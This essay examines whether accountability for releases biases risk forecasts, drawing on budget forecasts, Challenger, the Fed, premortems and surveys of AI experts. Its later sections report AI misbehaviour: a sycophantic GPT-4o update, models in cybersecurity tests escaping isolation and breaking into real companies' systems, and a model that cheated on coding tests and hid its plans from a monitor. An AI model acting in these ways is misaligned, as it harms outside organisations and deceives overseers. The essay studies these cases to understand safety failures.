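Accountability for results can even make forecasts too pessimistic. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It then adopted a stricter commitment to balancing the budget, and from 1994 to 2004 it overestimated its deficits, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing the target. Similarly, a lab team that expected blame for unpleasant surprises might overstate a model's risks.

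### Taking the forecast away from the treasury

Some countries have given part of their official forecasting to people who aren't responsible for balancing the budget. Frankel reports that since 2000, panels of independent experts in Chile have estimated the long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit counts as temporary, so a government can't describe every deficit that way. Chile's official forecasts haven't been too optimistic, even in booms, and on average they have underestimated growth a year ahead by 0.8 percentage points.

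That is encouraging, but it is the record of one country. Frankel's Chilean data also start in 1977, long before the panels existed, so the average alone can't show that the panels made the difference. Chile was also lucky that the price of copper, its main export, rose between 2003 and 2008, which would have made many cautious forecasts of government revenue look wise or even too low.

One study that Frankel reviews found that the American president's budget office forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Another found that Japan's official growth forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too high at a 16-month horizon and less accurate than private ones. In the Netherlands, where a separate agency forecasts growth, forecasts were realistic at a time when those of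 other European countries were too optimistic.

The independent forecasters in these comparisons lived through the same events, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the whole bias. But the comparisons don't isolate the effect of having a stake, because the agencies also differ in staff and methods. Earlier studies found that Britain's forecasts weren't too optimistic, which fitted the idea that the euro rules caused the bias, but in Frankel's data Britain's forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP at three years. Official forecasts in South Africa and New Zealand were too pessimistic on average, so responsibility for a budget doesn't produce optimism everywhere.

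### Bankers who bought second homes

A minister's private expectations may differ from the published budget forecast. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studies the private expectations of managers in mortgage securitisation before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks packaged mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. After house prices crashed, many people suspected that these managers had expected the crash and said nothing.

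Cheng and colleagues studied when those managers had bought and sold their own homes, and at what prices. They took 400 people, many of them vice-presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. They compared them with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The data on purchases and sales came from public records.

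Managers who expected a crash could have sold a home or put off buying another, but as a group they did neither. Between 2004 and 2006 they were no quicker to sell than the analysts or lawyers. In 2005 they bought about 12 second or more expensive homes for every 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers, though the gap with the lawyers could be chance. The managers were especially keen to buy in southern California, where prices rose and fell further than in New York. Cheng and colleagues estimated that the managers' returns from 2000 to 2010, counting both homes and cash, were 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts'.

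This looks much more like sincere error than concealment. A manager who privately expected a crash would have had good reasons to hide it at work, where his bonus depended on more deals, but not to buy a second home and risk his own money. He might have planned to default and leave his mortgage lender with the loss, but managers and analysts borrowed similar shares of the purchase price, and the managers didn't favour states where lenders find it hard to pursue a borrower's other assets.

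The managers might also have bought homes just because they were getting richer. Among those who bought, average income was 37% higher during the boom than before it, a bigger rise than the analysts had. But they didn't buy more cautiously relative to that income, as people might if they expected the good years to end. They also sold many of these homes in 2007 and 2008, often after losing their jobs. Some managers may still have expected housing prices to fall, and Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether anyone bet against the housing market in other ways.

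We can't tell from the managers' sincerity what caused their error. The job may have persuaded them that house prices were safe, or people who already believed it may have gone into the business. Comparing people within the industry helps a little. The 161 managers who worked for firms issuing the securities did worse with their homes than the 239 who worked for investors buying them. Trading homes cost the issuers' managers 6 percentage points more, measured against keeping the homes they had in 2000. The issuers' managers had to get deals done, so this resembles a comparison between a lab's product staff and colleagues with less at stake in the release. But the managers had chosen which side to work on, so the comparison isn't an experiment.

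Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the information available may also have been too poor for anyone to spot the bubble. A result in an earlier draft by Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) counts against this: property lawyers, who knew the housing market but did not work in securitisation, did better with their own homes than the managers did. If that is right, the managers' problem was probably something about their particular position in the housing market rather than their closeness to it.

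### One in a hundred, or one in a hundred thousand

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, and wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at roughly 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

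The programme ended in 2011, so it is possible to check both figures. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. At 1 in 100 one would expect 1.35 losses. At 1 in 100,000 the expected number is

135 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00135,

and the chance of two or more losses is about 0.00135² ÷ 2, or roughly one in a million. The engineers were very nearly right, and the managers were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

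However, the engineers weren't bystanders, since they also worked on the shuttle and had a stake in its success. The managers were closer to the schedule and budget but further from the hardware, so they may simply have known less. The numbers are also rough, because Feynman drew on existing reports and interviews, some of them informal, rather than a survey of everyone involved. He left open whether the managers believed their own figure. They might have given it to reassure the government and protect their funding, or they might have believed it because they so rarely heard from the engineers.

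The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another explanation in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on a long study of NASA's records and interviews with participants. The accident started in a joint of a booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to hold back hot gas. The design didn't allow for any damage to the seals. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one. After studying the problem, they concluded that the joint could tolerate that much erosion and recommended flying again. More damage turned up on later flights, but each time the shuttle had come home safely, and people came to expect what had begun as a warning sign. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Feynman similarly wrote that the standards in NASA's flight readiness reviews often grew gradually less strict.

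Vaughan accepts that NASA was under great pressure to keep to its schedule, but she doesn't think that anyone deliberately traded safety for a launch date, which is the better-known account. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Vaughan found that the officials had followed NASA's rules. Years of reviews had already classed the damage as an acceptable risk, and the engineers' evidence about the cold looked weak by the standards that both sides normally used. The engineers had helped to create that situation by recommending that NASA accept the damage on earlier flights.

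If the simpler account is right and pressure to launch is the problem, a lab's risk estimates should be worst in the last weeks before a release and improve if the lab postpones it. If her account is right and people have come to see warning signs as normal, the estimates will have drifted over years, and a delay won't correct them. Suppose several models in a row give the same worrying result in a safety test, and the company releases each without visible harm. Staff could start to treat the result as routine, even those who gain nothing from the release.

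We can't tell from Challenger how often this happens. People study it because it ended in disaster, but engineers in many organisations accept oddities that turn out to be harmless. Treating a safe flight as evidence of safety is also reasonable up to a point. The 24 successful shuttle flights before the disaster were good evidence against a 1 in 5 chance of disaster per flight, but they were hardly any help in distinguishing 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000.

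### The central bank's two sets of forecasters

Institutions responsible for an outcome sometimes forecast it better than outsiders do. The Federal Reserve is responsible for controlling American inflation, which its economists also forecast. In 2000 the economists Christina and David Romer compared the Fed staff's inflation forecasts with private ones and found that the staff's were clearly better, and that someone who had both would have done well to ignore the private ones almost entirely.

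The policymakers who set interest rates did less well. Twice a year, the members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) made their own forecasts, with the staff's forecasts in front of them. In 2008, Romer and Romer, in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, worked out which mixture of the two would have predicted events best:

best forecast = (a × staff forecast) + (b × policymakers' forecast).

For inflation and unemployment, the best prediction put a weight of about 1 on the staff's forecast and about 0 on the policymakers', so anyone who had the staff's forecast could learn almost nothing more from the policymakers'. The results for economic growth were less clear. The policymakers' disagreements with the staff helped to predict unexpected changes in monetary policy, which suggests that the policymakers still acted on their own views.

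This fits the distinction between accuracy and delivery accountability fairly well. The staff's task is to get the forecast right, while the policymakers answer for how the economy does. Both work at the Fed, and the policymakers could see everything in the staff's forecast. The staff also seem to do well on subjects for which the Fed isn't responsible. *Fiscal Forecasts at the FOMC* reports that the staff's forecasts of the government's budget had little bias and contained useful information that the CBO's forecasts lacked.

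Romer and Romer's finding that policymakers added nothing to the staff's forecasts doesn't show that having a stake biased them towards good news. The two sets of forecasts also aren't quite comparable, because policymakers assume the interest rates they think would be appropriate, which may differ from the ones the staff assume. The finding may also no longer hold. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that in more recent years policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts, and that they added most when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. In Frankel's budget data, official forecasters did worse in those conditions.

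The Fed is therefore a counterexample to the idea that working inside a responsible institution makes people worse forecasters. It is weaker evidence against the claim about AI labs, because the people who assess a model's risks there may also have helped build it and may gain from its success.

The last column of this table rates how well each case shows that responsibility caused the error, not how large the error was.

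| Who was responsible, and for what | Direction of error | Strength of the causal evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisers, for helping a buyer or seller | Towards the client's side, even in private | Fairly strong for taking a side, because the experimenters assigned the parts; weak for pay |
| Lead investigators, for their own clinical trials | Too optimistic, most of all about timing | Weak: no bystanders forecast the same trials |
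| Governments, for their budgets | Usually too optimistic, more so further ahead | Moderate: some independent forecasters did better, but they differed in other ways |
| Securitisation managers, for mortgage deals | Too optimistic about house prices, apparently sincerely | Weak to moderate: issuers did worse than investors, but people chose their jobs |
| NASA managers, for the shuttle programme | Far too optimistic | Weak: one disaster, and managers also knew less than engineers |
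| Federal Reserve policymakers, for inflation and employment | No clear direction; at first no improvement on the staff | Weak: later policymakers did improve on the staff |

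## Does responsibility for shipping narrow the failures people imagine?

Nobody has tested whether people imagine fewer ways for a system to fail when they are responsible for shipping it. Experiments show that people overlook failure modes even when they have nothing to ship, so when a lab misses one, the cause may only be an ordinary human limit. In two well-documented AI failures, people at the companies had already discussed or described part of the problem, but no test caught it in time.

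### Cars that won't start

Engineers often plan for failures with a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into possible causes and each cause into more specific ones. It helps only with causes that somebody thought to include. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe experiments they published in 1978 on whether people notice when causes are missing from a tree.

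Researchers showed students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Other students did the same with a tree that had only three of the six main branches. The instructions warned everyone that the main branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

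Students put most of the failures from the missing branches under the branches they could still see, when they should have put them under "all other problems". The researchers also tried one of the shortened trees on professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people said |
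| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students; starting system, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

When the same three branches were missing, students moved about a sixth of the missing failures into "other", and mechanics moved about two-fifths. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems harsh given those numbers, although the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing branches but still didn't adjust fully.

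In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also gave the car a lower overall chance of failing to start. The invented researcher made the same kind of mistake when she added up four dangers but left out a fifth, and so reported 8% instead of 20%.

The mechanics had no stake in the imaginary car, so responsibility can't explain what they missed. Their results also count against the stronger claim that insiders forecast worse than outsiders, because the people who knew cars best noticed more of what was missing. AI researchers' knowledge may help them less than it helps a mechanic who has seen hundreds of faulty ignitions, because nobody has seen most of the ways a much more capable model could cause harm. Slovic and colleagues cite research by Kates on people living on flood plains, who struggled to imagine a flood bigger than any they had experienced and treated recent floods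 as the worst that could happen.

### Testing what a program is supposed to do

Software testers don't get a complete list of the ways a program can go wrong either. They usually have a specification of what the program should do. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) ran two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software. The testers mostly checked the functions the specification described. If a specification said only that a form accepts ages from 0 to 120, such a tester might enter 35 and 70 but never enter −4 or leave the box empty. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, choosing tests that could support an idea over tests that could refute it. More expertise and fuller specifications reduced the habit but didn't remove it.

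*Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (2005), a review, estimates that for every test that challenges a program, testers run about four designed to show that it works. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) asked testers to think aloud as they worked. The testers got their ideas for what to check largely from the specification.

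A lab's list of tests to run before a release could guide people's attention in the same way. Someone accountable for delivery has little reason to invent an extra test that might cause a delay, and neither does someone accountable only for completing the list. If lab staff do think too narrowly, the fixed list may be part of the cause, whatever they are accountable for.

### Imagining that the project has already failed

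People can often think of more failures when asked in the right way, such as through a premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down reasons why. *The premortem* (Collins) traces the idea to an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who found that people came up with about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. The experiment counted the reasons but didn't assess their quality. Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem, later wrote that the technique made people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons, a much stronger claim than the experiment supports.

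Better evidence comes from Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose work Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which method each team had used, rated the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at finding the serious risks that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. The participants could evidently think of these failures, but were less likely to do so when brainstorming.

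People who imagine their own failure may favor explanations that don't implicate them. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, pursued a health goal or solved anagrams. Imagining their own failure made participants less confident, which is usually the aim of a premortem. But they tended to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, rather than their own skill or effort, and they did no more than the other participants to improve their results. A team doing a premortem on its own model might similarly list criminals, careless customers and reckless rivals before a flaw in how it trained the model.

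Even this isn't a test of responsibility, because Gandhi didn't compare people imagining their own failure with people imagining someone else's. The other experiments on fault trees, software testing and premortems didn't vary what people were responsible for either. Experimenters could easily do so by giving everyone the same product and the same incomplete fault tree, paying half of them a bonus if the product launched on time, and asking everyone what the tree had left out. If the people offered the bonus found fewer of the missing branches, even when the experimenters paid for each one found, that would be good evidence that responsibility for shipping narrows the failures people imagine.

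Klein's examples also suggest that some failures look unimagined only because nobody has mentioned them. In one military project, a team member who had said nothing until the premortem pointed out that the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. It then emerged that the developers had a shortcut that would help but had been reluctant to mention it. More creativity wouldn't have helped this team much, because people on it already knew about the problem and a solution.

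### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. The company scored it on questions about mathematics, coding, personality and other topics. Experienced staff talked to it in what they called "vibe checks". Separate safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version.

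The update's scores looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about a change in its tone and style than about sycophancy. The hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and no other test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because a few testers felt uneasy. It released the model, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

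Many people had already identified the problem. Staff at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published guidelines for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Other OpenAI researchers were studying whether people become emotionally reliant on chatbots, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, many of them at the rival lab Anthropic, had shown in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and that training on such preferences can make models more sycophantic. That paper came out about eighteen months before OpenAI's release.

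The GPT-4o update is poor evidence that people responsible for a product can't imagine how it will fail. As with the damaged seals before the Challenger disaster, people knew of the problem but didn't give it enough weight. The update is better evidence that a product's success can be a misleading test of its safety. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, then relied heavily on users' reactions to decide whether the result was good enough. People tend to like being flattered, so the flattery that testers had partly noticed could help the model do well both in training and in OpenAI's evaluation. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

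OpenAI did fail to foresee some things. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when the company tested them alone, but it now thinks that together they weakened the training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Experts in other fields have made this mistake too. Slovic and colleagues cite the designers of the DC-10 airliner, who hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. OpenAI also hadn't fully appreciated how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

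It isn't clear how much delivery accountability contributed to this. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone had promised a release date, who argued for and against the launch, or whose pay or promotion depended on it. A company also has an interest in describing its failures as honest oversights, though OpenAI did admit that it launched the update despite its own testers' doubts. Its rules may have mattered as much as its incentives. Before the update, OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception and false statements more to track progress than to stop a launch. Afterwards it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only a matter of judgement.

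### Security tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

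In Anthropic's tests, a model had to find information hidden on a made-up network. The designers assumed that the network was sealed and told the models they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits, which would have mattered much less if the models could have reached only fictional ones. Anthropic admits that a test range full of invented targets "may appear to be low-risk", which probably explains why neither company was watching more closely. OpenAI's designers seem to have made a different mistake, since their environment was isolated and the models found a way out.

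Anthropic had also not considered how a model would behave if the exercise itself was confusing. In a fuller assessment in September, it wrote that it had never run a cybersecurity test that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and could not be solved within its intended limits. Its models faced such a situation in these incidents, and some explained away good evidence that they were attacking real systems.

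People had also described parts of this failure beforehand. Writers outside the labs have worried for decades that a capable AI might escape a closed environment. Anthropic had described milder versions of the behaviour in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In one case, a model in a simulated business found reasons to justify price fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. In another, a model recklessly searched a computer for users' login details. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were more severe cases of failure modes it already knew.

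These warnings were too general to prevent the incidents. A risk list that included "the model acts recklessly" and "the model escapes" would have been correct, but nobody would have learned from it to check whether a contractor's test network was connected to the internet. Forecasts of distant risks could be too general in the same way. Someone may correctly give a 20% chance to "loss of control over AI" and still not know what to look for.

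Responsibility for shipping probably isn't the main explanation here. Anthropic had some interest in running the tests promptly, since they were meant to find out what the models could do before release, but Irregular wasn't launching a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and has no product to ship, also had an incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), one of Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The institute had connected the model to the internet on purpose, so it hadn't made the same mistake about a sealed network, but presumably it hadn't expected what the model did.

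Anthropic's stake in its models may have had more influence on how it first explained its incidents. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their makers intend). It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

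By September the company had changed its mind on both points, deciding that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about their beliefs based on what they said. When it reran the newest model from various points in the exercise, the model usually continued the attack, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. The first account was kinder to the company's models than the evidence later justified, as one would expect from motivated reasoning. But Anthropic had published it only a week after starting its review, and blames the mistake on its hurry to tell people. It also corrected the account itself within about six weeks, even though the correction made its models look worse.

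### What safety frameworks leave out

After each of these failures, the companies added tests for what had just gone wrong. OpenAI began adding sycophancy checks to its release process, and Anthropic added an exercise with a deliberate misconfiguration and no permitted solution. These changes are sensible, but they resemble how people respond to earthquakes. Slovic and colleagues note that sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after a quake and then gradually fall. Anthropic expects its tests to still have other gaps.

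Labs try to look further ahead in their safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but these track only a few risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy have concentrated on chemical and biological weapons and on the automation of AI research. An MIT study of expert opinion divides AI risks into 24 domains, from discrimination to the concentration of power, and by a simple count the labs' frameworks leave out most of them.

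The most revealing omission is persuasion, which the first version of OpenAI's framework tracked by how well models could change people's beliefs. The April 2025 revision dropped that category, but OpenAI can't have failed to imagine a risk it was already measuring. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including its guidelines for models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The sycophantic update came out the same month, but the two events may have little to do with each other, since a sycophantic model often just agrees with what people already think.

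Anthropic also works on risks outside the main thresholds of its framework. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm that the company found people attempting with its models, including influence operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud. Anthropic's staff plainly know about these dangers, so leaving them out of the main thresholds was a choice about what the framework is for.

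Companies have good reasons to keep a framework short. It concerns catastrophes, and most of the 24 domains contain harms that are serious but more gradual or local. A company can also measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack much more easily than whether it makes society less equal. A framework that covered every harm might not commit a company to anything specific.

But responsibility for shipping could influence which risks a lab sets thresholds for, even if everyone involved is good at imagining failures. A risk threshold can delay a release, whereas a team that looks for misuse afterwards can't. People responsible for releases therefore have a reason to prefer such a team to a threshold, especially for risks that are hard to measure and easy to argue about. If they act on that preference, labs should tend to drop risk categories as their models approach the thresholds, and keep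 those where the models are still far from them.

The evidence on persuasion doesn't settle whether responsibility for shipping narrows the failures people imagine. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Both companies were under pressure to release competitive models, so that pressure alone can't explain why one dropped a risk and the other added a similar one.

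### Failures that insiders described first

Lab researchers are sometimes the first to describe a new way for their own models to go wrong, which suggests that responsibility for shipping doesn't narrow their imagination a great deal. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in March 2025 by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one such failure. The researchers were training a model to solve programming tasks, and it sometimes cheated, for example by making the tests pass without doing the work. It often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could spot it. The researchers then penalised the model for writing such plans, and with too much of this pressure it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

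This finding was awkward for a lab because it undermines an obvious way of making a model look safer. Outsiders had argued on theoretical grounds that training against a detector might teach a system to evade it, but few of them could have run this experiment, which required training an advanced model and reading its unedited reasoning.

As a second example, Anthropic's system cards described reckless behaviour and biased reasoning before the cybersecurity incidents came to light. This example is weaker because outsiders may have noticed similar behaviour in other models earlier. Anthropic also found its July incidents before the victims did. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by then had detected the activity, and only Anthropic and its partner had the records that revealed it.

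These examples don't rule out that researchers with no stake in the product would have found more failures. Labs also choose what to publish, so outsiders don't see the failures that researchers noticed but kept to themselves, or never looked for. Much of this work comes from safety researchers, whose job is to find problems. The hypothetical researcher with three weeks to get a model released may have the same access to its records but much less time or reason to search them.

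## Do lab staff predict different risks from outsiders?

Most surveys have found little difference between the forecasts of people in the AI industry and those of other experts. This is weaker evidence against the claim about lab researchers than it sounds, because the surveys that compare the groups mostly ask about AI's capabilities and economic effects, while those about catastrophe tend to report one figure for all respondents. In addition, many of the "industry" respondents work at companies that don't develop frontier models.

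### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most detailed comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first results. Philip Tetlock, who ran many of the experiments on accountability, is a co-author.

By the third survey, 339 experts had taken part: 76 highly regarded computer scientists, 76 staff at AI companies, 68 economists and 119 researchers at policy organisations. Experts earn $2,000 a year if they answer every survey, and can win prizes for accuracy. They typically spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

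The questions included how well AI would do on a hard mathematics test and what share of American taxi rides would be driverless by 2030. Murphy and colleagues selected 68 forecasts that clearly reflected how fast people expected AI to advance. The four groups form six pairs, giving 68 × 6 = 408 comparisons. Only 32 of them (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

Murphy and colleagues consider the 32 significant results similar to what chance would produce. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would give about 20, so 32 is somewhat high. But the same people answered many related questions, so a few accidental differences could easily show up several times. Half of the comparisons, such as those between economists and policy researchers, don't include industry.

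This result counts against the popular idea that people at AI companies expect much faster progress than other experts do. It is weaker evidence on whether having a stake in a release distorts risk forecasts, because predicting a high score on a mathematics test doesn't threaten a release.

LEAP also gives people different incentives than they have at work, since their managers aren't the audience and accuracy can win a prize. Even if insiders and outsiders gave LEAP identical risk forecasts, insiders might still underreport risk when they forecast for their companies.

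### Who counts as industry

Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. Another 21 worked for other leading model developers or well-funded AI companies, or had contributed to major language models. The remaining 35 either joined by other routes, such as a colleague's recommendation, or were first recorded by LEAP as academics but turned out to work in industry.

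People at the top labs were also less likely to take part. They made up 18% of the experts LEAP invited but 8% of those who responded. When Murphy and colleagues gave lab staff's answers extra weight, the overall results hardly changed. However, weighting can't recover the views of people who didn't reply, and the comparisons between groups were unweighted. If the most loyal staff, or those busy with an upcoming release, were less willing to answer, LEAP would underrepresent the people the claim is mostly about.

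Someone who works at a frontier lab isn't necessarily accountable for a release, so a fair test would need to record what people are accountable for as well as who employs them.

### Differences too small to see

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) drew its industry group more narrowly, from organisations behind frontier models. It compared their forecasts with those of economists, policy researchers, the general public and superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. Forecasts varied much less between groups than within them.

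But the study had only 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals. The smallest difference that a comparison of two groups is likely to detect is roughly

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and the answer is in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The 2.8 comes from adding 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, to 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 27 and 25 people the result is about 0.8.

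A difference of 0.8 standard deviations is big. If people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, it equals 16 points, the gap between the invented researcher's real belief of 20% and the 4% she writes down. Even if every industry professional in the study lowered their forecasts by that much, the study would have a one in five chance of failing to detect the difference.

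LEAP can detect smaller differences. Its second survey included 57 industry professionals and 97 policy researchers (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). For groups of these sizes, the formula gives about 0.47 standard deviations, or 9 percentage points in the same example.

However, the wide definition of industry makes a real effect harder to find. Suppose that working at a leading lab lowers people's risk forecasts by 0.8 standard deviations and that working elsewhere in the industry has no effect. If 20 in every 76 industry respondents work at a leading lab, the average for the whole group falls by only

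0.8 × 20/76 = 0.21 standard deviations.

A comparison of 57 people with 97 would detect a difference that small only about a quarter of the time. LEAP would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

So when these studies find no significant difference, it is a mistake to conclude that there isn't one. A better approach is to ask which differences the data rule out. If 57 industry professionals and 97 policy researchers gave exactly the same average forecast, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about a third of a standard deviation below zero to a third above. That would rule out a huge gap between the two groups, but not a modest one. (These calculations also assume that answers are spread fairly evenly around the average. A few people who give very high probabilities can make averages less reliable than this.)

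A difference between groups can matter even if it is small compared with the disagreements within them. If two groups of equal size differ by half a standard deviation, group membership explains only about 6% of the variation in their answers. In the example above, that difference would still be 10 percentage points, enough to change a decision about a release.

Combining the 27 industry professionals and 25 policy professionals into one group of 52 "AI experts" would make the average more stable, but it would hide any difference between them. That difference matters here because policy professionals may know a lot about AI but generally aren't responsible for releasing it. If the industry group put some risk at 4% and the policy group put it at 20%, the combined average would be about 12%, which matches neither group's estimate.

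Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they expected such AI at different times. The same could be true of disagreements about catastrophes. If so, industry staff and outsiders could still expect different levels of harm, even though LEAP found that they expect similar progress.

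### Forecasts of catastrophe

LEAP asked about harm directly in its ninth survey, in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median member of the public 35%.

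Forecasters also estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a world where AI advances slowly until 2030 and remains an assistant to human workers, and another for a world where it advances rapidly and can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
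| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These results group industry professionals with computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, so they don't show whether people at AI companies were more optimistic. Superforecasters gave a higher chance of a major harm event than the experts did, but most of LEAP's experts don't work in industry, so this gap is weak evidence about how having a stake affects forecasts.

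Asking about slow and rapid progress separately is a good way to look for such an effect, because a single overall estimate can hide it. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two possible worlds, that an outsider gives rapid progress a 25% chance and agrees with the median expert about the risks by 2100. Her overall estimate is

(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 2%) = 4%.

An insider thinks rapid progress is 60% likely, but is 40% more optimistic about what follows. He puts the risk at 6% if progress is rapid and 1.2% if it is slow:

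(0.6 × 6%) + (0.4 × 1.2%) = about 4.1%.

Their overall estimates are almost the same, but he is much more optimistic than she is about each world. If industry staff answering these questions in LEAP gave lower risks than outsiders for the same rate of progress, that would support the claim better than any comparison of overall estimates. It still wouldn't prove the claim, because insiders might know more about how well the safeguards work.

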